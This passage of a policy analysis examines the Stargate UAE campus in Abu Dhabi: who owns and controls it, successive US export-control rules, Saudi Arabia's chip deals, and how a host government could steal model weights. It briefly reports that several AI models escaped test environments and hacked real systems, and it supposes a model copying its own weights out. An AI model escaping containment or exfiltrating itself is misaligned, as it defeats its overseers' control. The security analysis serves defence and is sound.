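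G42 builds through a subsidiary, Khazna Data Centers, which Patel and colleagues describe as its colocation business. A colocation company owns or leases a building, supplies power and cooling, and rents space to customers who bring their own computers. If Khazna uses this model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI and Oracle will be tenants that hold the passwords to their own computers, while Khazna controls physical access and electricity. Some G42 chips will probably be in the same buildings, since Helberg has referred to clusters that G42 both uses and owns.

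| Question | Stated by officials or companies | Not known |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the land? | Only that it is in Abu Dhabi | The owner, presumably the emirate or one of its companies |
| Who owns the buildings? | G42 builds them, through Khazna | Whether Khazna will keep them, and whether the partners hold shares |
| Who owns the chips? | Nvidia supplies Stargate UAE; Emirati companies and funds are buying American chips, according to the UAE Embassy | Who buys the chips for Stargate UAE, and how many on the campus will belong to G42 |
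| Who runs the data centers? | OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE; American companies across the campus, according to Lutnick | G42's share of the daily work, and who employs the guards and technicians |
| Who may use them? | American hyperscalers, approved cloud providers and, through them, their customers | Who approves the providers, and whether anyone may train leading models there |
| Who can switch them off? | Nothing | Whether either government has a legal right to, and whether anyone can disable the chips remotely |

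The last row matters most for seizure and leverage, but there is no public information on it. Several parties could stop the cluster. OpenAI could delete its models and Oracle could shut down the software, at least until somebody forced them out of the building. The Emirati authorities could cut the power. The US government could order American companies to leave and could block spare parts and new chips. But switching a cluster off is easier than keeping it running against the other side's wishes. The published terms don't show whether the Americans could prevent the UAE from running the chips after a takeover, the case Aschenbrenner worried about.

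The row on users does not show a disagreement about what the campus is for. The Commerce Department emphasized American companies, while Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, called Stargate UAE "nation-scale sovereign infrastructure" that would connect every Emirati government agency to the best AI models. Both descriptions can be true if Emirati ministries buy services from OpenAI and Oracle. But a government whose ministries rely on the cluster has a strong reason to want it kept running during a dispute with Washington. It would also have more to lose by seizing the site, because the American companies could withdraw the models its own offices depended on.

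### Construction up to December 2026

The Commerce Department used "first phase" to mean the whole first gigawatt, but many news articles use it to mean only the first 200 MW of that gigawatt.

The project started slowly, and in June 2025 American officials had not yet decided what security conditions to attach to the chips or how to enforce them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. Later that year, G42 executive Talal Al Kaissi told a Dubai technology fair that the first 200 MW should be running by the end of 2026 and that G42 was talking to other American cloud companies about the remaining 4 GW. Builders had begun structural, electrical and plumbing work, and suppliers had delivered some of the equipment with the longest waiting times, according to Varghese's *New update on Stargate UAE*. G42 would not confirm a completion date for capacity beyond the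 first 200 MW.

In May 2026, a year after the announcement, Al Otaiba confirmed that the UAE had received the first batch of advanced Nvidia chips. The embassy did not say how many chips arrived or who received them. Microsoft had already accumulated more than 21,000 Nvidia chips in the country by November 2025 under licenses from the Biden administration, so "first" probably means the first under the new partnership or the first for G42.

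The target opening date slipped slightly. The promotional site UAE Preferred had advertised the third quarter of 2026 for the first 200 MW and three years for the full gigawatt. By June, the goal was to open before the end of the year, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026).

The embassy page gives a higher figure of 500 MW due in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the other sources, including the ambassador's own statement of May 2025, which gave 200 MW. The higher figure might include other buildings on the campus, or it might be a mistake. G42 was still citing 200 MW in October 2026, so that is the better figure.

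After Iranian missiles and drones hit the UAE in the spring of 2026, officials began to reconsider putting all of the campus's planned 5 GW in one place. Four people familiar with the plans told Reuters that the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country. Two people expected the first phase to continue at the original site with added protection. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" but that the details were under continuous review.

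Spreading the data centers out would weaken one of the Gulf's main attractions, the ability to add gigawatts at a single site. It would also make the campus less suitable for training one huge model, unless engineers learn to train across distant sites. This would mildly ease Aschenbrenner's concern by making an AGI cluster in the UAE less likely. But companies would have more buildings to guard against theft.

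On 26 October 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told a Dubai conference that the UAE could reinvent itself as an exporter of intelligence instead of energy (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*). Xiao thought the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42 had not named any overseas customers or forecast its export revenue. The company still expected the first 200 MW in 2026 but gave no date.

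There is no public sign that the 200 MW had started running by early December 2026. It may start before the year ends, or some of the chips may already be in testing. The capacity certainly in use is much smaller, and most of it predates the agreements. In November 2025, Microsoft was serving AI models from its 21,000 chips, which would draw about 40 MW at 2 kW each, less than 1 percent of the planned 5 GW. G42 also runs its own chips in Khazna's existing data centers.

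### Saudi Arabia's agreements

Saudi Arabia made its AI deals in the same week, as part of a $600 billion commitment to invest in the United States described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025). Its counterpart to G42 is Humain, an AI company backed by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. According to Patel and colleagues, Humain planned to install 500 MW of Nvidia systems and up to 500 MW from Nvidia's rival AMD over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300 chips. By November 2025 it wanted 600,000 Nvidia chips and had agreed to a 500 MW data center with Elon Musk's xAI, but the Commerce Department authorized only up to 35,000 chips, the same as for G42. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia announced a program of about 27,000 chips and 84 MW. Humain still says it will build more than 6 GW. It is seeking an initial $2.5 billion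 from investors, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah. That would pay for a quarter of a gigawatt at most. The Saudi plans are more scattered than the Emirati ones, with no single campus for American operators, and they depend more on a state-backed company buying chips for itself. Aschenbrenner's worries about seizure therefore apply to Humain at least as strongly, although on a smaller scale so far.

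### The forecast and the advice

Dubach's 2026 scorecard counts what he calls the Gulf chip pivot among the forecasts in *Situational Awareness* and the Patel interview that came true. As evidence, Dubach cites the construction of Stargate UAE, the chip licenses for G42 and Humain, and Humain's installation of its first 18,000 chips. He credits Aschenbrenner with seeing the Gulf's importance before the deals arrived. (He also gives Stargate UAE an eventual capacity of 5 GW, which is the figure for the whole campus.)

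This counts modestly in Aschenbrenner's favor. His question about doing the Manhattan Project in the UAE was rhetorical, not a prediction with a date. Altman's interest in building there was already public in June 2024, so Aschenbrenner was partly describing plans he had read about. His insight was that these plans would matter and that the Gulf would compete for some of the world's largest clusters. The 2025 announcements support that view, but the hardware does not yet, since at last report the first 200 MW of the planned 5 GW had not opened.

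His correct forecast that companies would build in Abu Dhabi doesn't support his advice to keep the clusters out of the Gulf. Washington didn't take that advice, but this doesn't show whether it was right or wrong. Testing it would require a valuable model in an Emirati data center and a host with a reason to take it. Nobody has reported a theft or seizure at the campus, but this is weak evidence because the campus has so far held very little worth stealing.

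## US rules on AI chips and data centers in the UAE

Companies can ship chips to Abu Dhabi under the 2025 framework only if American export law allows it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, changed its policy on chips for the UAE four times between October 2023 and July 2026. The strictest version would have limited the share of its compute that an American company could keep in the UAE. The current policy lets G42, the Emirati armed forces and eight American companies import chips with no limit on quantity.

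### How an export license works

An export license is the US government's permission to ship controlled goods to a particular buyer for a particular use. The exporter applies for the license, so for a G42 order the applicant would be Nvidia or a company that builds its chips into servers. Microsoft has to apply when it ships chips to its own data center abroad. Most of these chips are made in Taiwan, but US law covers them because the factories there depend on American technology.

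BIS estimates that one application takes 29.7 minutes to complete, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the text of its July 2026 rule. Officials then consider who the buyer is, what the chips are for, and whether they are likely to end up somewhere else. For some less powerful chips bound for China, exporters can send BIS an advance notice instead of seeking an ordinary license. The notice's required contents, set out in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), suggest what officials want to know. They include the total computing power of the cluster the chips will join, what the same buyer has received in the past year, and whether outside customers will use the cluster through the cloud.

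BIS shares license applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, which normally have 30 days to respond. Disagreements go to a series of committees and, in principle, to the president. The process should take at most 90 days, but politically sensitive cases can take much longer.

Approval often comes with conditions. A license can limit the number of chips, name the building where they must stay, exclude certain customers, and require reports or inspections. Most licenses last four years, and BIS can change, suspend or revoke one without notice.

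Revoking an export license is most useful before the chips ship. It stops later shipments, and a buyer may still need American permission to transfer its chips to another company inside the UAE. But BIS cannot retrieve chips that are already there. It can impose fines and block further exports of chips and parts, which is a serious threat to a buyer that wants the next generation. Licensing therefore gives Washington considerable control over who gets chips, but much less over a government that has decided to keep the ones it has.

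### The 2023 requirement

BIS restricted China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. A year later it extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries, partly to stop Chinese companies from getting the chips indirectly.

The new license requirement was based on existing country lists. Export regulations sort countries into overlapping groups, with friendly countries mostly in Group A and countries of concern mostly in Group D. The requirement applied to countries in D:1 (national security), D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (arms embargoes), which includes China. The UAE was in D:4, according to the law firm Covington, so its AI companies needed licenses because of an older concern about missiles.

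The license requirement covered American companies in the UAE as well as Emirati ones. It did not limit how many chips the country could have, and BIS decided each application separately. Microsoft's first chips in the UAE arrived under such licenses.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the much more ambitious Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a license to send the most advanced chips anywhere in the world. It also introduced the first export controls on model weights, which applied to the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. In the preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS warns that such models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out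 cyberattacks and run mass surveillance.

BIS then made exceptions that varied by country. Companies from the United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Japan, Finland and Taiwan, could ship chips to one another's countries with little more than a certificate. China and other countries under arms embargoes could get almost none. The UAE was among the many countries in between, which could get limited numbers of advanced chips.

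An American company could get a general approval to build in the in-between countries if it kept at least 50 percent of its AI compute in the United States, at least 75 percent in the United States and the 18 partners combined, and no more than 7 percent in any other single country.

An Emirati company such as G42 could apply for a separate approval, whose ceiling rose to about 320,000 H100s per country by the end of 2027. Buyers without any approval shared a national quota of about 50,000 H100s over three years. Orders totaling up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year per buyer were exempt.

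These limits would have been a serious problem for the Abu Dhabi campus. At Epoch AI's rate of 253,000 H100-equivalents for the first 200 MW, G42's ceiling would have allowed it about 250 MW of its own by the end of 2027. American companies had more room, but not enough for 5 GW. The AI Futures Project's estimates imply about 20 GW of AI compute worldwide at the start of 2026. Even if American companies had owned all of it, 7 percent would have been 1.4 GW. To fill the campus they would have needed about 71 GW among them, and each would have had to use its whole Emirati allowance. (The rule counted computing performance, so power is only a rough substitute.)

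If the United States has 50 GW by 2028, as the project forecasts, and its share of the world total stays at three-quarters, the world will have about 67 GW. The Diffusion Rule would probably have delayed the full campus by several years and spread it among many companies, but it would not have forbidden the campus.

This rule was the closest American law came to the 2024 argument. It required each company to keep at least half of its compute in the United States, and at least three-quarters in the United States or democratic partner countries. It also specified which countries counted as partners, which Aschenbrenner had left open. American companies were very unlikely to put their largest clusters in the Gulf under the rule, because each could place no more than 7 percent of its compute in any one country there.

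The BIS rule was weaker against theft of model weights. An American company could have sent controlled weights to its own data center in Abu Dhabi without a separate license if the building met certain security standards. Even a site with 7 percent of a company's compute can hold a complete copy of the weights. BIS therefore relied on security at the site to protect them, whereas Aschenbrenner would have kept them out of the Gulf. The limits on compute shares offered more protection against seizure, because they capped how much a host government could take from any one company.

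### Abandonment in May 2025

The law firm Gibson Dunn expected much of the Biden administration's policy to survive under Trump. Its *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) argued that the concerns behind the rule would "continue to motivate Trump Administration officials" and advised companies to start preparing.

BIS had given companies until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI diffusion rule. On 13 May, during President Trump's tour of the Gulf, it announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the rule would stifle innovation, burden companies with new requirements, and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. BIS also told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule in the meantime and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).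 The campus announcement came on 15 May, the day companies would have had to start complying.

The diplomatic complaint was reasonable. Poland, Portugal and Israel were all outside the trusted group, and rationing Portugal's chips had no clear benefit for American security. But BIS could have fixed that by adding countries to the group. Instead it dropped the compute shares altogether, and the timing suggests that the Gulf deals were part of the reason.

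Covington noted in July 2026 that BIS had neither formally rescinded the rule nor issued a replacement. In practice, officials went back to the 2023 requirement, so shipments to the UAE still needed licenses but had no fixed quantity limits.

### The November 2025 authorizations

Under this older system, the Commerce Department approved G42's first large purchase on 19 November 2025, along with one for Saudi Arabia's Humain. Hancock reports that the department authorized up to 35,000 GB300 chips "to both G42 and Humain", which could mean 35,000 each or 35,000 between them. The first reading, for a total of up to 70,000, is much more likely because BIS licenses a shipment to a named buyer, and two companies in different countries would have no sensible way to share one allowance.

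By Just Security's estimate of power per chip, G42's 35,000 chips would use about half of the campus's first 200 MW. The department made the approvals conditional on strict security and reporting requirements, but did not publish those requirements. This was ordinary licensing, with a named buyer, a maximum number of chips and conditions, and it lasted less than eight more months for the UAE.

### The July 2026 rule

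The new rule took effect on 10 July 2026, four days before it appeared in the Federal Register. The law on export controls exempts such rules from the usual public comment period. BIS classed the rule as "not significant" and estimated that it would spare exporters about 50 license applications a year, saving them 25 hours and $950.

BIS began by taking the UAE off the D:3 and D:4 lists and adding it to Group A:5, which already included Japan, South Korea, Australia, India and most of NATO. Members of Group A:5 can receive many sensitive goods under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA), which covers some military equipment, satellites and parts for nuclear power stations.

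This change alone would have loosened chip controls more than BIS wanted. Once the UAE had left D:4, the requirement that BIS was enforcing would no longer have applied, and anyone in the country could have bought Nvidia's best chips without a license. BIS therefore kept a license requirement specifically for the UAE. For the most powerful chips, its legal basis is the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which the administration had abandoned before the Gulf deals but never removed from the regulations. That rule now provides the main control on chips going to the UAE. The UAE is also the only A:5 member for which BIS requires chip licenses.

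Finally, BIS drew up a list of approved recipients who don't need a license:

| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under STA | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | No date |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | No date |
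| MGX | No, but BIS intends to view applications favorably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies | No, but they can ask to join the list | No, unless BIS adds them | Not applicable |

The approval for government agencies doesn't cover state-owned companies or contractors. Companies that want to join the list apply to BIS, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary license applications, have no role in the procedure.

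The rule doesn't limit how many chips an approved recipient may import. It includes neither the limit of 500,000 chips a year nor the 20 percent share for G42 that the press reported. Those limits may exist in the unpublished commitments, and Nvidia's limited supply also restricts imports. In 18 months, the published law went from a planned cap for the UAE of 7 percent of any American company's compute to no cap.

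The government's place on the list is the hardest part to reconcile with the 2024 argument. Aschenbrenner worried that a Gulf government would seize American companies' chips, but under this rule the Emirati Ministry of Defense can order its own. The ministry therefore has less reason to seize anyone else's, but it could also use its own chips to run a stolen model.

### What G42 has to do by April 2027

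G42 and Core42 received approval for only nine months. BIS explains that they will have to apply again to stay on the list if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The binding note is slightly stricter, because under it their approval expires on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 may therefore still need BIS to act even if it becomes a U.S. company in time.

The rule doesn't define "US company", so G42 might have to move its headquarters, register in an American state, or sell a majority of its shares to Americans, which Emirati officials have reportedly promised. Registering in Delaware would change almost nothing in Abu Dhabi. If Americans owned a majority of the company, an Emirati seizure would take property from Americans, and US courts could give orders to its directors. In either case, the buildings and chips would stay in the UAE.

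The deadline gives Washington some influence over G42 until April. But chips that arrive before then can stay even if the approval lapses, so G42 has a reason to import as many as it can before the deadline.

### The duties that remain

The final recipient and every end user of a shipment must be on the list of approved recipients, so G42 can't import chips on behalf of an unlisted Emirati company. But the buyer who pays for the chips doesn't have to be listed, so an Emirati fund could apparently finance a cluster for OpenAI without being approved itself.

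China-related restrictions also still apply. Exporters need a license to send the chips to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the company operates in Abu Dhabi. They may also need one if they have reason to know that someone will use the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, where the model is for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Covington advises exporters to check this before shipping. BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with local authorities to watch for smuggling.

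The rule sets no security standard for data centers and doesn't require inspections, live monitoring, or reports on which customers use G42's chips. The November licenses did have security and reporting conditions, but BIS can attach conditions to a license only if the buyer needs one. Export law therefore doesn't obviously require G42's monitoring system, which the State Department has called voluntary, while G42 remains on the list. BIS could still insist on the system when it decides whether to renew the approval, and it can remove a company from the list if it is dissatisfied with what it finds.

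This matters less for American companies, because they want to protect their own models and American prosecutors can charge their executives. The published law requires much less of G42 than the strict American monitoring that Mowshowitz wanted.

### Why BIS relaxed the rules

The stated reasons mostly concern the UAE's close ties to the United States. The Federal Register text cites decades of cooperation against Iran and the armed groups it supports, and the UAE's designation as a Major Defense Partner in September 2024. It says the UAE played "a key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran in 2026. It also cites more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade.

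Only the last of these bears directly on whether the chips will be safe. The others show that the UAE is a valuable partner whose interests currently match Washington's. That matters, because a government that depends on American protection against Iran would lose a lot by betraying American companies. But BIS doesn't discuss model weights, or what would happen if those interests diverged.

Aschenbrenner asked whether a country was a close ally and a democracy, a test the UAE can't pass. BIS asked, in effect, whether a country was a close partner with decent customs controls, and the UAE does well on that test.

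Rules that change this often are also an unreliable basis for a campus meant to last decades. BIS could reverse the July rule as quickly as it issued it, again without public comment. This risk gives the United States some protection, because G42 knows its chip supply can stop, but it also gives the UAE a reason to look for other suppliers.

### A tax on building abroad

Four months after this relaxation, Trump appeared to change direction. At a White House press conference on 20 November 2026, he announced that American companies building data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax", and added that he hadn't yet told his own officials (Mollman 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*).

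Trump gave no rate, date or list of affected companies. The White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the event but published no policy, according to The Next Web's *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (2026). There was still no sign of a policy in early December. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, though a president can raise the cost of building abroad in other ways, such as by attaching terms to export licenses.

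It isn't clear that the tax would apply to Abu Dhabi, since the American companies will probably be G42's tenants there. A tax on data center builders might not cover them, but a tax on operators would apply to OpenAI and Oracle. That could backfire by giving American companies a reason to leave and G42 a reason to buy the chips and run them itself, which would give the Emirati state more direct control of the compute. *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026) suggests that uncertainty about American policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* treats the threat as a new risk to $153 billion of planned projects in the region. Both could be right, since projects that depend on American tenants might suffer while state-backed companies gained.

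Trump told reporters that he was keeping data centers out of other countries "because China will take all of them" (quoted in Daly and Cooper, 2026, *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*). He may have meant that China would seize the buildings, obtain the chips or win the business. Aschenbrenner gave a similar-sounding reason, but he was more specific and worried first about what the host government would take.

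Trump and Aschenbrenner differ most clearly over allies. Trump's only example was a data center in Finland, a democracy and NATO member that was one of the 18 partners in the Diffusion Rule. It would be hard to argue that China would seize a data center there, and Aschenbrenner's argument gives no reason to object to one. Trump's July rule had made it easier to build in the kind of country that Aschenbrenner did object to.

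Trump also had economic and political motives that are mostly absent from the 2024 argument. He regretted that chipmaking had moved abroad and wanted the jobs in the US. *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them* (Rainey, 2026) reports that he spoke soon after reports that Nvidia chips had reached China, and after midterm elections in which voters showed considerable hostility to data centers. He urged towns to accept data centers and demand money in return.

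A tax is an odd way to address a security problem because, as Trump conceded, companies could still build abroad if they paid it. The security argument for the tax assumes that a cluster in the wrong country could shift the balance of power, and the revenue would be poor compensation for that.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed tighter controls of their own. Three bills were under discussion in late 2026:

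- The AI Overwatch Act, as introduced, would let Congress review and block sales of advanced chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with arms sales.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of verifying their location.
- The MATCH Act is about the machines that make chips, and would press allies to match American limits on selling them to China.

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Hancock reported on 18 November that supporters wanted to add them to the annual defense bill, which Congress usually passes in December. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had called for their passage a week earlier. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, also wanted chip controls in the defense bill. Turmoil at Nvidia that month, including the departure of its chief executive, Jensen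 Huang, had given supporters new arguments.

The bills would have little effect on where data centers are built. The AI Overwatch Act is aimed at adversaries, so its main provisions wouldn't cover the UAE, and the MATCH Act doesn't deal with finished chips. Only the Chip Security Act would have much direct effect in Abu Dhabi, where it could show whether G42's chips were still in the building. It wouldn't show who was using them, or stop the Emirati government from taking them over without moving them. None of the three would restore the Diffusion Rule's compute shares.

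## Stealing model weights from a data center abroad

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner gave one technical reason for thinking that a host country could steal AGI weights. He wrote that side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from the physical traces a computer leaves as it works, are "a lot easier" for someone with physical access to the machine. Later research supports this. The risk added by a site in Abu Dhabi is harder to estimate, because he also thought that foreign spies could already steal the weights from American labs.

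### What a host government adds

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarizes a 2024 report that the company's chief executive wrote with RAND. The report identified 38 distinct ways to attack a model's weights. Some need only a network connection, so a hacker in Beijing can attack a server in Abu Dhabi or Texas, and distance makes no difference. Others need somebody in the building, and a host government can easily put somebody there.

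At Stargate UAE, G42's subsidiary Khazna will probably control physical access, and G42 is paying for the buildings, according to OODA Loop. G42's chairman is also the UAE's national security adviser, so an Emirati intelligence officer who wanted unsupervised access to a server might be able to ask G42 for it instead of breaking in.

The state also has power over the people who work there. Most workers in the UAE are foreigners, and the government can arrest them or cancel their residence permits. Microsoft has almost 1,000 staff in the country, of 40 nationalities. Few of them are likely to have access to model weights, but a spy needs help from only one or two. Chinese agents can bribe or threaten employees in the United States too, but they have to hide from the FBI.

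The host could also plant surveillance devices during construction. In the 1980s the United States discovered that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of its new embassy in Moscow. The servers in Abu Dhabi come from American suppliers, but local firms will probably do much of the building, cabling and maintenance.

Finally, a host government can use its own law to order a company to admit inspectors or hand over data, and forbid it to tell anyone. American authorities sometimes do this too, but a company can challenge them before an independent judge, which it would be unwise to count on in Abu Dhabi. The unpublished commitments between the two governments may restrict such orders.

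Theft is also much easier to hide than a seizure. Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so the US government might never learn of the theft. The threat of losing future chips therefore deters only a thief who expects to get caught.

### Encrypting a model while it runs

Companies have long encrypted files in storage and in transit. But model weights are vulnerable while a chip is using them, because the chip has to decrypt them first. Confidential computing uses hardware features to protect data during use. The processor keeps the decrypted data in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or secure enclave, which even the machine's administrator can't read.

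*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how confidential computing works on Nvidia's recent chips. The hardware encrypts traffic between the main processor and the AI chips, and among the AI chips, to protect the model weights, users' questions and the answers. The machine also produces a signed report of the software it has loaded, a step called attestation. An engineer in California can check this report before trusting the machine with a model.

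In principle, OpenAI could run a model in a building full of people it doesn't trust. Side channels are one reason this may fail in practice. A computer's power use, radio emissions, noise and timing all vary with what it is calculating, and someone who measures them can sometimes work out the secret data it is processing. Aschenbrenner mentioned research that used only a computer's noise to find where a player was on a video game map. Such leaks are usually far too slow to carry a whole model, but they could still reveal an encryption key, which is tiny. Anyone who has the key can read a copy of the encrypted weights.

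### What the research of 2025 and 2026 found

In the fall of 2025, researchers showed that attackers with physical access to a server could defeat the leading versions of confidential computing. A team from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham extracted sensitive data from protected servers with equipment that cost less than 50 euros. Soon afterward, another attack, TEE.fail, defeated the newest protections in Intel and AMD processors. Nvidia relies on those processors for attestation, the process of verifying that its chips are secure, so the attack could break that too, SecurityWeek reported. An owner might therefore trust a machine that was no longer protected.

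Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand physical attacks. The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. Nvidia's protection has a similar limit. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of that protection, treats sophisticated physical attacks on the chips as out of scope.

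The chipmakers' position is reasonable for most customers. A bank that rents servers in Virginia mainly wants protection from hackers and other customers, and it can rely on Amazon to guard the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centers resist physical attacks better because the attacker can't reach them, but guards offer little protection if they work for the attacker.

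None of these accounts describes the theft of a leading model's weights, and stealing a whole model from a large cluster would presumably be harder than stealing secrets from one server. But the findings undermine the hope that, with encryption alone, it wouldn't matter who hosts the servers. According to *TEE Anchor*, a proper fix requires changes to the processor itself, so a software update won't be enough for servers already in place. Aschenbrenner wanted better hardware encryption but had already warned against relying on it alone.

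### The defenses proposed for the Gulf

The day after the campus announcement, Patel and colleagues argued that the United States could manage the risk with four layers of defense.

The first layer is cybersecurity matching that of the best American cloud companies. American-led teams of friendly hackers would test it at Emirati expense. The second is hardware. Weights would stay in secure enclaves, and operators would monitor every channel through which a file could leave and limit its speed. A leading model takes up only a few terabytes, but transferring a 3-terabyte file at 10 megabits per second would take four weeks. The third is physical security, with cameras in and around the buildings and unannounced inspections. The last is personnel security, with background checks, training against insider threats, and regular contact with American and Emirati intelligence agencies.

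All of this would help against Chinese spies or a corrupt employee acting alone, but less against the Emirati government. Limiting network speeds doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, though the file on it should be encrypted. Contact with Emirati intelligence wouldn't protect the weights if Emirati intelligence were stealing them. Patel and colleagues compare the layers of security to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes rarely line up. That assumes the holes are independent, but a host government could create several at once by pressuring the guards, the technicians and the landlord.

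Inspections also protect weights less well than chips. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, said in May 2025 that preventing chip smuggling was easy because an inspector could simply count the server racks. Counting racks would not reveal whether someone had copied the weights.

Patel and colleagues thought side-channel attacks were manageable if builders installed countermeasures before the machines started running. They wrote this about five months before TEE.fail, and their view now looks too optimistic.

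American operators are probably the best of the proposed defenses. In a policy statement on its projects abroad, OpenAI promises that nobody will get access to its models without its direct approval, and that it will monitor everyone who has access. An Emirati agent would have trouble tampering with a server unnoticed if OpenAI's own staff were in the building day and night, but the public terms don't cover whether staff will be there around the clock.

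Defenders of the agreements can also point to Emirati promises. Al Otaiba called the arrangement a new "Gold Standard" for securing models and chips, Fortune reported. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists G42 among twelve AI developers with published safety policies. G42 also has a binding agreement with Microsoft, drafted by the companies in consultation with both governments, to meet or exceed American standards for cybersecurity and physical security. These promises give G42 good reasons to behave well as a company, but they are weaker evidence about what the state would do if it badly wanted a model.

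### How secure the American labs are

RAND's 2024 report also sorted defenses into five security levels (SL1 to SL5), which specialists still use. A system at SL1 can stop amateurs. SL3 should stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, and SL5 should stop most of their top-priority operations.

Thiergart, who co-leads a task force trying to make SL5 possible, estimated in *Security* in May 2025 that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the labs at about SL3, with some SL4 measures at Anthropic. In its own standard for protecting weights, as quoted by AI Lab Watch, Anthropic promises protection against most attackers but not against state programs that specifically target the company.

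The labs have improved since Aschenbrenner called their security terrible, but they remain below the level he thought AGI would need. They also still make simple mistakes. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally revealed information about its unreleased Mythos Preview model, and then the source code of its programming tool. In April an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to get into the model. The group could apparently only use the model, which is much less serious than having its weights.

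On 30 November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the work includes better protection for model weights. Anthropic evidently doesn't think its current security is good enough for its next model.

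AI models themselves have also become a threat. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that several companies' models escaped from test environments that summer and in some cases hacked real systems. A model that can do this might one day copy its own weights to an outside server, and it could do so as easily from a data center in Texas as from one in Abu Dhabi.

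*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which contains the task force's draft rules, gives an idea of how much is missing. The rules are meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. The servers would stand in shielded rooms with no wireless devices and no connection to outside networks. Two specially vetted people would always have to be present and would escort everyone else, including repair technicians. In some rooms, guards would have to respond to an alarm within five minutes. In Abu Dhabi those guards would presumably be Emirati, unless the United States stationed its own.

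The task force wants labs to have the option of this security by 2028 or 2029. It warns that some of the features can't be added to a finished building on short notice. The first Abu Dhabi buildings were already going up when the draft came out, so their designers could at best have followed the older government standards that the draft draws on.

RAND's levels rank attackers by skill and resources, so they also need some adjustment for a host government. The UAE is probably not among the world's top few cyber powers, but the data center is on its territory, and a moderately skilled agency with access to the building may be as dangerous as a much more skilled one on another continent.

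### Abu Dhabi compared with Texas

Model weights could be stolen from a data center in Texas as well as one in Abu Dhabi, so the risk of theft should count against Abu Dhabi only to the extent that it is higher there.

| Way to get the weights | Texas | Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Remote hacking | Possible | About equally possible |
| Recruiting an employee | Possible, with the FBI looking for it | Easier, above all for the host's own agents |
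| Tampering during construction | Hard for a foreign state | Easier for the host, whose company builds the site |
| Handling a running server | Needs a break-in or an insider | Needs pressure on the landlord or the operator |
| Legal orders | From American authorities, with independent courts | From Emirati authorities as well |

The Abu Dhabi site is worse in four of the five rows, mostly because of the host. The added risk of theft by China is smaller, unless the host helps China.

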